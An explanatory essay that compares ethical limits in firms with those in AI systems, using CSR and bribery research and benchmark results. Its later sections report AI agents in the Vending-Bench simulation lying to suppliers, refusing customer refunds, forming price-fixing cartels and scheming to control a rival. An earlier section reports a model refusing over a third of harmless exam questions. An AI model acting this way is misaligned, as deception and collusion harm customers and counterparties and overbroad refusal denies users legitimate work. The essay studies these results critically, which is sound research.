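# Do lessons about ethics and competition in human organizations apply to AI?

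## What is being compared, and when does a lesson apply?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, money and staff. Many of their AI systems have ethical limits. An ethical limit is a rule or disposition that keeps its holder from doing something that would otherwise help it win, such as a bank's refusal to launder money or a chatbot's refusal to help someone build a weapon. Whether such limits can last under competition is an open question in AI safety and governance. People who try to answer it often look to human organizations, which have a much longer record. Some firms, professions and armies kept their ethical limits and did well, while others dropped them when the pressure rose. It is unclear how much of that record applies to AI.

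Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, takes the hopeful view in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (December 2025). She argues that no customer asks for a less safe product, so the market will partly regulate itself. She compares Anthropic's habit of publishing its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's release of crash tests. The film of a dummy flying through a car window looks bad, but a buyer who learns that the maker then improved the car may well choose it.

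*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the opposite inference from firms that cut corners. It argues that if competition led such firms to neglect safety, AI companies that proceed carefully will give an advantage to those that do not. Ford, losing ground to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, racing Airbus, tested a new flight-control system inadequately, and two crashes killed 346 people. A Union Carbide subsidiary cut spending on maintenance and training at its Bhopal plant as profits fell, before a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984.

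One argument relies on three disasters and the other on a few trusted brands. Because these firms were chosen for their outcomes, they cannot show how often cutting corners or being honest benefits a firm.

The crash-test comparison also doesn't separate ethical limits from quality. A model that invents fewer facts is a better product, and no rival gains by making its own model worse at this. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and that Salesforce's clients in finance and health care wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, because they thought it more secure. But Kahn attributed much of Claude's success to its performance, above all at coding, and an Anthropic executive told Kahn that customers trust the model to do what they ask, which is closer to obedience than to restraint.

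Daniela Amodei's later example fits the definition better because the company gave something up. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, she said that safety and business had been aligned until recently, and that the tension now is about time. Anthropic had held back a new class of model because of what it might do in cyberwarfare, while customers were asking for it. Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February interview that the company's safety work makes commercial pressure "even harder", as Fortune (2026) reported. Apparently, Anthropic's concern for safety both helped and hurt its business in the same year.

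Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about this because a safe AI that cannot compete may go unused.

### Three meanings of "AI"

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model or alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that can add, change or remove behaviour. Some developers keep their weights private, but anyone can download those of an open-weight model and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), modify them without restriction.

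An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and messages. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that it works with little or no human oversight. The report lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents can do.

People who say that ethical AI will or will not survive may be talking about the developer (the company that trains a model), the deployer (the person or organization that puts the model to use), or the AI agent itself.

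Lessons about human organizations apply directly to AI developers and most deployers, because these are themselves firms, hospitals or ministries. Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that history gives little reason to expect corporate ethics to survive the pressure of quarterly earnings. His most recent example is OpenAI, which announced personalized ads in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. The generalization may be doubted, but it is based on evidence about companies, and OpenAI is a company. Lessons about the people in organizations apply to an AI agent only by analogy, because it has no salary, no career and no family to answer to.

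One company can hold two of these roles. According to Kahn, Claude drafted about 90% of Anthropic's code by late 2025, so Anthropic both develops and deploys the model.

In other cases the developer and the deployer disagree about ethics, as in a dispute that Abiri describes. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department named the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The developer had an ethical limit and was penalized for it, while the deployer rejected that limit. It is less clear whether the model had the same limit. Anthropic trains Claude on a long published "constitution", which encourages Claude to refuse certain orders even from Anthropic, but the document covers the general-access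 models and not necessarily those that the military uses. In the dispute, Anthropic relied on a contract. By several accounts, American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Anyone who asks whether "the AI" kept its ethics in this episode therefore has to specify whether they mean the ethics of the developer, the deployer or the model.

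### Comparing corporations with advanced AI

The analogy between firms and AI agents predates current AI systems. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations are already artificial agents, and that people who worried about a takeover by intelligent machines had overlooked them. A corporation has goals, makes plans, acts on them and can outlive its members. Kuipers thought it also lacks a conscience, since it cannot feel shame or guilt, and some corporations treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business. Kuipers did not think this was inevitable. A board may lawfully consider interests other than the shareholders' if it can show that doing so serves the company's long-term value.

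The comparison later became common in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, described three conclusions drawn by people who accept it. Some conclude that corporations are themselves the threat. Others say that corporations have made humanity much richer with fairly minor side effects, so superintelligence should not worry anyone. Others hope to control AI with the methods that have worked on corporations. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* used the track record of corporations as a reason to doubt the standard argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* answers that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, so they are a better test of how very powerful organizations behave.

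Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the most systematic account of where the comparison fails. Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers published, mostly around 2015–2017 according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The Arbital article compares a corporation with a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and lists differences that invalidate inferences from one to the other. The AI could improve its own algorithms, but a corporation can't redesign the human brains it runs on. The AI could also think faster, whereas hiring more people does not speed up any single train of thought. It could enlarge one mind instead of adding people who have to talk to each other, and it could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

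To explain the point about speed, Miles distinguished throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes. A large firm has enormous throughput, but its latency can't be better than that of its slowest necessary person. Miles thought this slowness was a big part of why governments manage to control firms at all. The quality of a firm's plans is also limited, because the firm will not adopt a plan that is too good for its managers to recognize. AISafety.info gives an example of this limit from physics, saying that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

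Most of this concerns how powerful an AI could become, not whether its ethical limits would survive competition. For that second question, Arbital's remarks about people matter more. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. Even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans, who might balk at a monstrous enough order. And every corporation deals with governments, rivals and trading partners whose people think as fast as its own. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), on whether AI systems should count as legal persons, makes the related objection that a corporation's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. It seems that the people in and around firms provided part of the restraint, rather than the firms themselves.

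Some of the disanalogies apply to today's models, not only to a superintelligence. For example, copying a model means copying its weights, so the copies are exact.

### A test for whether a lesson carries over

A lesson about human organizations applies to an AI agent only if the same cause is at work in both cases. Counting resemblances won't settle whether it does, since an AI agent resembles a corporation in some respects, an employee in others and a spreadsheet in a few. Arbital warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it and defends it against the other's.

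The way to test whether a historical finding applies to AI is to look for the mechanism that produced it, list the conditions that mechanism needs, and check whether AI meets them. The answer can differ for the developer, the deployer and the AI agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Roberto Tallarita's observation that investors, like AI programmers, can write down some rules but cannot foresee every situation. Firms still run tolerably well on incomplete contracts, but whether AI will run well on incomplete instructions depends on why those contracts work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) attributes their success to law and culture, which supply implied terms where the written ones run out. The lesson therefore applies to AI only if AI can also draw on law and culture to fill the gaps in its instructions. People do this with little effort, but the paper treats it as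 something researchers would have to build into AI, and proposes a research agenda for doing so. Present language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and custom, so the condition is probably nearer to being met than it was in 2018, though a model may know a norm and still not act on it.

The crash-test comparison applies less well to AI. Good crash-test results help sell cars because buyers can see the results, will ride in the car themselves, and can choose another maker. A business that buys access to a model can find out how often the model invents facts, and the business suffers when that happens. It is much less clear that the business would notice, or pay for, the model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon, since the victims would be other people.

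### When dropping an ethical limit pays

Many of the mechanisms that held firms to their ethical limits did so by making it expensive to drop them. A simple inequality, the keep-or-drop condition, helps to keep track of the expenses. It is a device for exposition, and the numbers below are invented. Dropping a limit pays if

T(g − r − qF − h) > K

Here g is what the holder gains in each period from acts that the limit had ruled out. The reputational penalty, r, reduces this gain. It is the business lost because others trust an offender less, and it excludes fines and damages. The chance of a legal penalty in a given period is q and its size is F, so the expected penalty is qF. The loss from staff who refuse or leave is h. T is the number of periods over which these gains and losses continue, and K is the one-time cost of removing the limit, for instance by replacing managers and rewriting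 procedures.

Earlier examples have already involved these terms. Kuipers's corporation that books penalties as a business cost is considering qF, and Arbital's employees who might balk correspond to h. Alignment researchers call something close to g the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost by making a system safe. *Alignment Tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it, which are finding the will to accept it and reducing it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) leaves open whether training a system to respect the law would worsen its performance or improve it, and calls the second possibility an "alignment subsidy". In that case g would be negative, and dropping the limit would gain nothing.

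Suppose a firm would gain 10 per period, and would lose 4 in trust, 2 in expected penalties (say, a 10% chance of a fine of 20) and 2 through its staff. The firm looks five periods ahead.

| Case | Net gain per period | Total over 5 periods | Cost of removal (K) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 2 | 10 | 12 | Keeps the limit |
| Removal becomes cheap | 10 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 2 | 10 | 1 | Drops it |
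| Lost trust costs less (r = 1) | 10 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 5 | 25 | 12 | Drops it |

Only the cost of removal, K, has changed in the second case. The firm is no greedier than before, and its customers, courts and staff are just as strict. Over five periods, a K of 12 outweighs any net gain below 2.4 per period. A K of 1 outweighs only a net gain below 0.2, so the running penalties have to cancel almost the whole gain to keep the limit in place. This is why it matters that developers can train some limits away.

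Once the net gain is positive, a longer horizon T favours dropping the limit. In the starting case, the firm breaks even at six periods and profits after that. This may seem odd to anyone who expects patience to encourage honesty. Patience does so when the loss of trust grows with time, but the condition holds r fixed.

It also leaves out discounting, so a gain five periods away counts as much as a gain now. This matters when gains and penalties arrive at different times, as with the Pinto, whose sales came before the jury's verdict. It leaves out rivals' responses too. In a real market, rivals may drop the same limit, and then the first firm to drop it loses its advantage, while any firm that still keeps the limit is at a disadvantage.

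The condition also doesn't account for those who keep a limit even when they would benefit from dropping it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may be an example. Or the company may have judged that losing trust and staff by accepting the terms would hurt it more than losing the contract. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

Applying the condition to an AI agent also requires identifying who weighs the gains and losses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contrasts an AI that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second mostly weighs qF, which the first ignores. But the developer, the deployer or whoever else holds the model weights usually decides whether an agent's limits stay in place, so the condition should use their gains and losses.

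## What did ethical limits cost firms?

No firm publishes the profit it gave up by keeping an ethical limit, so the gain from dropping one (g in the keep-or-drop condition) is hard to observe. Researchers have usually compared firms instead, and since the early 1970s they have produced more than 2,000 studies of whether firms that behave better also earn more. Many of these studies measure corporate social responsibility (CSR), roughly what a firm does for society or the environment beyond what the law requires. Others use the environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria that investors use to rate firms.

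A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies into one average. Here the average is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means that how well a firm behaves doesn't help predict its profits, and 1 means that the two rise together exactly.

### A small positive link

The best-known of these averages is fairly high. *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003) found an overall correlation of about 0.36 between firms' social and financial performance, according to a 2008 summary by the business school TIAS. The paper covered 52 studies, according to *Strategic CSR* (2019). The link was stronger for accounting profits than for stock-market measures. It was also stronger when conduct was measured by a firm's reputation for responsibility, which is a little worrying, since people who know that a firm is thriving may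 think better of its conduct.

That figure includes a correction for measurement error. Noise in the measures of conduct and profit makes any real correlation look weaker, so the analyst divides the observed correlation by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures (the share of each measure's variation that isn't noise). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5 (invented values), an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes about 0.16. The correction is standard, but its result depends on how noisy the analyst thinks the measures are.

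Later averages were lower. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh reviewed the field in 2009 and found a small positive link. The widest survey, published in 2015, pooled 60 earlier reviews covering about 2,200 studies. Its average correlation was 0.11, or 0.15 after correcting for noise. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even 0.15 means that differences in conduct account for only about 2% of the differences in financial results.

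In the 2015 survey, roughly 90% of studies found no negative link, but this figure makes the evidence look better than it is because it includes neutral and mixed results. In the reviews that simply counted results, 48% of studies found a positive link, 7% found a negative one, and 45% were neutral or mixed.

The survey also defined good conduct broadly. Its search terms included human capital and corporate governance, and governance had the highest share of positive results, at 62%. A firm with well-trained staff and an alert board is probably better run than its rivals, but it hasn't given up anything profitable.

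In the most thorough analysis since then, *CSR and firm profitability* (2023), Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues examined 7,800 results from 512 studies and again found a small positive link. It was stronger in industrial sectors, and stronger in China than in the United States. They also found publication bias towards statistically significant results.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that ethics pays

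Good conduct and profit probably don't go together only because profitable firms can afford good works, such as a charitable foundation. *Demystifying the impact of moderators* (2026), a meta-analysis of 82 studies, found that better conduct predicted better financial results later, while good financial results did not predict better conduct. Hirsch and colleagues likewise found smaller effects in studies that treated conduct as the outcome to be explained.

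But the order of events doesn't rule out a common cause. Competent managers may both treat their staff decently and run a profitable business, so the decent treatment could come before the profits without causing them. Firm size may be another common cause, since Hirsch and colleagues found that the estimates depended on whether a study had controlled for it.

Publication bias is a separate problem. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. An imprecise study with a standard error of 0.10 needs an estimate of about 0.20 to pass, while a precise study with a standard error of 0.02 needs only 0.04. If researchers leave their insignificant results in a drawer, the imprecise studies that do appear will tend to report the largest effects. Analysts can look for this pattern by fitting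 a line through all the published results:

reported effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

A b₁ well above zero is a sign of bias towards positive results, and b₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

Researchers disagree about how much of the link survives such corrections. The sociologist Katja Rost and her colleague Thomas Ehrmann analysed about 2,600 estimates from 162 studies and, according to the University of Zurich, concluded that CSR does not improve financial performance. When they corrected the data behind two well-known meta-analyses that had found a benefit, no significant link remained. Their paper, *Reporting Biases in Positive Research Paradigms in Management* (2014), is more cautious than the university's announcement. In it, they call their evidence of bias strong but tentative, and they call the evidence for a financial benefit weak. *How Does ESG Performance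 Affect Earnings* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, covers 44 newer studies of American and European firms. After correcting for bias, it found that the effect on return on assets (profit divided by the value of what a firm owns) was indistinguishable from zero.

*Demystifying the impact of moderators*, by contrast, found no publication bias. But it used 152 results, and Hirsch and colleagues had about fifty times as many, which makes bias much easier to detect. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) also found that average correlations in economics, finance and accounting journals were only about half as large as those in journals on social issues in management, which is suspicious because the underlying firms presumably didn't differ that much. The true average is probably positive but very small, or zero.

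The results also depend on whether a study measures companies or investments. In the 2015 survey, 57% of the studies of individual companies found a positive link, against about 16% of the studies of investment funds and indices. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance*, a review from New York University, also finds robust evidence of a benefit only for companies. A fund's returns can fail to show a benefit to the companies it holds, because the fund charges fees and the price it paid for their shares may already reflect their good conduct. The company studies are therefore the relevant ones for judging what an ethical limit costs the firm itself.

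Flammer's 2015 study of shareholder votes comes closer to an experiment. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals that would commit the firm to a social or environmental measure. Firms where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote are probably similar in wealth, size and quality of management to firms where it wins 49%. Chance largely decides which of these close votes pass, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the proposal. Flammer found that share prices rose when proposals narrowly passed, and that the firms later had better accounting results.

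This is better evidence of a causal benefit than any of the correlations. But the design covers only proposals that split the shareholders almost evenly. Most social proposals lose by a wide margin, and many of those losing proposals might have been bad for the firm. Shareholders also rarely vote on whether a company should stop paying bribes. Most of the votes they do hold on such proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore a proposal that passes.

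### Good works are not refusals

Nearly all of this research is about things that firms chose to do, such as cutting emissions, giving to charity or treating staff well. An ethical limit is something a firm refuses to do, and a firm may do good works without keeping such limits, or the reverse. For example, a mining company can build a clinic for a village and also bribe the minister who grants its licence.

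In practice, the firms that do good works might still be the ones that refuse to cheat. Schultze, in *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, calls it an unresolved research question whether firms that proclaim their responsibility then behave responsibly. If many don't, the studies are also misclassifying firms. A firm that publishes a good sustainability report but secretly pays bribes will be counted as responsible, and any profit from the bribes will be counted as evidence that ethics pays.

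The reasons good works might be profitable also apply poorly to refusals. *Strategic CSR*, which analysed 344 studies, identified four: a better reputation, staff and customers who return the favour, lower risk, and more innovation. Customers can see a clinic or a recycling scheme and reward the firm for it. When a manager declines to offer a bribe, people outside the firm usually can't tell, so they can't reward the refusal. Lower risk is the exception, because a firm that never bribes can't be prosecuted for it, even if nobody knows of its restraint.

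### What bribes earned

Bribery cases allow a more direct estimate of g. In *How much do firms pay as bribes*, Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis collected 166 prominent cases in which 107 listed firms had reportedly bribed officials in 52 countries between 1971 and 2007. They measured how each firm's value changed when it won the contract it had bribed officials to get, when investors knew about the contract but not the bribe. That change estimates what the misconduct was worth while it was still secret. Most research on corporate crime instead looks at what happens to a firm after the news breaks.

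A later version of the work used 195 cases from 60 countries, according to Asia Research News' *Understanding What Determines the Benefits of Bribery*. *What determines the return to bribery* (Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, 2021) found that the net present value of a bribe (the sum of all gains and losses, with later ones discounted), given that the firm gets caught, was close to zero for the median firm.

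At first sight this suggests that refusing to bribe costs a firm nothing. But a firm that is deciding whether to pay doesn't know that it will be caught. Let p be the chance that the bribe ever comes to light, C its value to the firm if it does, and S its value if it stays secret. The expected value is then

pC + (1 − p)S

If firms caught bribing roughly break even, the average value of a bribe is the value of a secret bribe multiplied by the share of bribes that stay secret. A secret bribe avoids the fine, so it should be worth more than an exposed one. To take invented numbers, if a secret bribe is worth 10 million dollars and half of all bribes are exposed, the average bribe is worth 5 million. The real share is unknown because nobody can count the bribes that stayed secret. But if being caught costs the typical firm no more than it had gained, bribery is profitable on average even when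 the risk of exposure is quite high.

This finding calls for caution because every case in the sample had come to light, and bribes that stay hidden may be smaller or better targeted. Some firms might have won their contracts without a bribe, in which case the bribe gained them less than the contract was worth. The returns also varied a lot. Cheung and colleagues found that firms gained more from larger bribes, after allowing for industry, country and type of firm, but they could explain little of the remaining variation. Rau told Cambridge Judge Business School that the team had tested many hypotheses about bribery and found strong support for only a few.

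Bribery may not be typical of misconduct either. A firm that pays a bribe shares its gain with an official, who can ask for more when the contract is valuable. But a firm that skips a safety test or dumps its waste in a river keeps everything it saves.

### Why a low net cost can hide a large gain

Profits already include whatever a firm lost through distrust, fines and departing staff. A study that compares the profits of firms with and without an ethical limit therefore measures something closer to the whole bracket in the keep-or-drop condition, g − r − qF − h, than to g alone. In the starting case of the earlier invented example, a researcher who looked only at profits would have seen a difference of 2 per period instead of the full gain of 10. The researcher might have concluded that the limit cost little, but the difference was small only because dropping the limit caused losses that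 offset most of the gain.

So the average cost of keeping ethical limits can be near zero even when g is large, as long as customers, courts and staff take most of the gain away. They can't do this when misconduct is hard to see, because fines are unlikely, customers have no reason to leave, and only the few employees who know about it can refuse. The cost of keeping a limit should then be close to the full value of g, which is high if the misconduct is very profitable. This conclusion rests more on reasoning than on data, since the best-hidden misconduct is never recorded.

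If AI resembles firms in this respect, ethical limits should make little difference to an AI system's performance on average, but the effect should vary widely between tasks. A limit should reduce performance a lot on tasks where breaking it helps and nobody is likely to notice. Researchers can test this more cleanly on AI than on firms. They can give the same tasks to two versions of one model, one with the limit and one without it, and measure g as the difference in scores before any customer, court or employee can react.

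## What do ethical limits cost AI systems?

An ethical limit can put an AI system at a disadvantage in two ways. The system may refuse a task, so the person who wanted it done gets nothing, or it may do the task honestly and earn less than a dishonest system would have. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but earnings lost through honesty are much harder to measure. The best-known evidence on those losses comes from a series of simulated vending-machine businesses and is easy to misread.

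### Refused tasks

GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 93.18% on it in benchmark results from 2026. When the evaluators counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Given that 37.62-point gap, the model must have declined more than a third of the questions.

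These refusals probably prevented no harm, because the questions came from an exam rather than from someone trying to build a weapon. The safeguards were presumably triggered by the subject matter, since a question about a toxin's chemistry looks much the same whether a student or a poisoner asks it. If so, most of the loss in performance came from limits that were too broad. A safeguard that could distinguish the two would lower performance on this test far less and still block the poisoner.

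The loss also depends on what happens after a refusal. When the evaluators sent the refused questions to another model, overall scores barely fell. A deployer with such a fallback would notice little beyond some delay and the price of running a second model. Similarly, a patient loses little when a doctor who won't perform a procedure refers them to a colleague.

But the fallback looks this good partly because the questions were harmless. If a question really would help someone make a weapon, the limit achieves little when the second model answers it, and the fallback doesn't help the deployer when the second model also refuses. A fallback can respect the limit and still be useful if the second model is weaker, and therefore less dangerous as an adviser, or has better-targeted safeguards.

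Training a model to refuse might also make it worse at the tasks it accepts. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Safety Tax* (2025). They took reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models became safer, but their scores on reasoning tests fell. Scores fell further when the training examples were short, immediate refusals than when the model in the examples reasoned first.

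That difference suggests that the method caused much of the loss. A model trained on thousands of abrupt refusals may learn to stop thinking as well as to decline. Huang and colleagues also added the safety training only after the models had learned to reason, and mixing the two kinds of training might reduce the loss. The experiment shows that safety training can lower reasoning scores, but the loss may be avoidable.

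### A simulated vending business

Honesty rarely leads an AI agent to refuse a task, so measuring its cost requires a setting where lying could make money. Vending-Bench, a test of AI agents built by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, is one such setting. According to the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the current version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine from a storeroom and sets the prices. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others close without warning, and customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

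The opening instructions tell the agent that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and that only the balance at the end of the year will count. An agent that pays refunds anyway is therefore giving up some of the money it was told to maximize.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an outside description of the benchmark, classes it as a measure of whether an agent stays coherent and reliable over a very long task. The benchmark wasn't designed to measure how honesty affects an agent's earnings. A high balance mostly reflects good purchasing and steady attention, mixed in with whatever the agent gains or loses by its ethics.

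The simulation also leaves out many of the penalties that real firms face. Andon Labs doesn't list the seller's reputation among the factors that affect sales, which include price, weather, season and day of the week. If customers keep buying from a machine whose owner cheated them, the reputational penalty (r in the keep-or-drop condition) is close to zero. The balance then reflects roughly the raw gain from misconduct, g, rather than what a dishonest shop would earn in a real city.

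In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized press coverage of a July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Arena scores aren't comparable with scores from the solo test, because rivals drive prices down.

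### The 2026 results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of $8,017 in the solo test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, Futurism reported. Opus 4.6 also cheated. It falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut, according to the blog Claude World. Opus 4.6 also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, according to Inc. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successes. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

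The model that cheated had also beaten its rival by a wide margin, which made cheating look profitable. In the next comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 used similar tactics and reached $10,937 alone, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only $7,524. But in the Arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while refunding its customers.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that testers found no case of the deception or power-seeking seen in those models, though Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, less often. It did much worse than previous models in the solo test and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Readers could conclude from the post's subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", that the better conduct caused the worse results.

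The deception returned two weeks later with Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test, and in the Arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8. If the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 shows that honesty reduces earnings, then Fable 5's loss to Opus 4.8 should show that dishonesty reduces them too.

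Claude Opus 5 set a solo record of $11,182 in July. In that month's Arena round, it came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200. The $400 gap between the leaders is too small to mean much, because Opus 5's solo balance has a reported spread of about $2,100 either way.

Some press reports confused the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record while breaking truces, among other things. Opus 5 set the record in the test it ran alone, where it had no rivals to make a truce with, and it didn't come first in the Arena. The mistake makes the $11,182 look as if it came from beating or colluding with competitors.

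The later models don't show a simple pattern either. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers but didn't collude when they competed in the Arena. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Models often misremember prices, so the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number deliberately.

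The table lists average solo balances, from the highest to the lowest, beside the conduct that the testers or the press described.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refunds, joined or proposed cartels in the Arena |
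| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about refunds, joined cartels in the Arena |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organized a cartel in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, paid refunds |

The models with clean records are at the top and bottom of the ranking. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had overtaken GPT-6 Astra by November with $16,484. But GPT-6 Astra had already shown that a model can do extremely well on this test without lying. This doesn't show that honesty costs nothing, since a dishonest copy of Astra might have earned more.

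### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Opus 4.8 lost money mostly through bad business decisions that honesty did not require. It sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice those that Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors and did not lower the price even after sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

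The testers then changed only how much the model reasoned. Opus 4.8 did much better at the "High" setting than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspected a memory problem. At "Max" the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its context window (the text it can consult at one time) faster and had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Both settings use the same weights, so the model presumably had much the same ethical limits in each. Ethical limits therefore don't explain a large part of the shortfall.

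Bargaining is the one item on the list where honesty may have played a part. Opus 4.7 was willing to mislead its suppliers, and Opus 4.8 apparently wasn't, so some of the difference in prices could be the cost of not bluffing. The training that made Opus 4.8 more honest may also have made it more trusting, and so easier to swindle. That would be a real drawback of the training, but a developer could fix it by teaching the model to recognize swindlers, without teaching it to lie.

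Unlike its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5 did not join cartels, and its balance in the solo run was $1,947 lower. Refusing to collude cannot explain that difference, because a solo run has nobody to collude with.

### What lies and unpaid refunds were worth

Looking at single acts of misconduct is more informative, because testers can estimate how much money each one could have brought in. In Vending-Bench, refusing refunds was worth an estimated $424 a run at most, about 5% of what Opus 4.6 earned.

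Unpaid refunds can't explain much of the fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 isn't in the top ten of the September leaderboard. The tenth model has $7,343, so Opus 4.8 trailed Opus 4.7 by at least about $3,590. If the $424 ceiling also applies to Opus 4.7, unpaid refunds account for at most an eighth of that gap.

Lies to suppliers probably matter more than unpaid refunds because they affect the price of everything the agent buys. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie saved up to 35 cents a can. At 35 cents a can, the savings on about 1,200 cans would equal a year of unpaid refunds. An agent that ends the year with more than $9,000 presumably sells several times that many items, though not all are sodas.

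But 35 cents is an upper limit on what the agent gained by lying. An honest agent could have asked for $1.00 without inventing a rival quote, and the supplier might have agreed or met it halfway. Asking for a low price is ordinary negotiation, as Andon Labs notes, and only the false price history makes it a lie. The gain from lying is the difference between the price the agent got and the price it would have got by bargaining honestly, and nobody ran the honest version of that conversation.

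Researchers could run it. They could give one model the same simulated year many times, and in half of the runs add an instruction to pay valid refunds and state only true prices. The obstacle is noise. A common rule of thumb for detecting a difference d between two groups, when individual results have a standard deviation of s, is that each group needs about

n = 16 × (s/d)²

runs to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Opus 4.7's balance has a spread of $1,181. If that figure is a standard deviation, detecting an effect of $424 would take about 124 runs of each version. The leaderboard uses five runs per model. At $104 in fees for a year of GPT-6 Sol, the whole experiment would cost about $26,000, which is within reach of any large developer.

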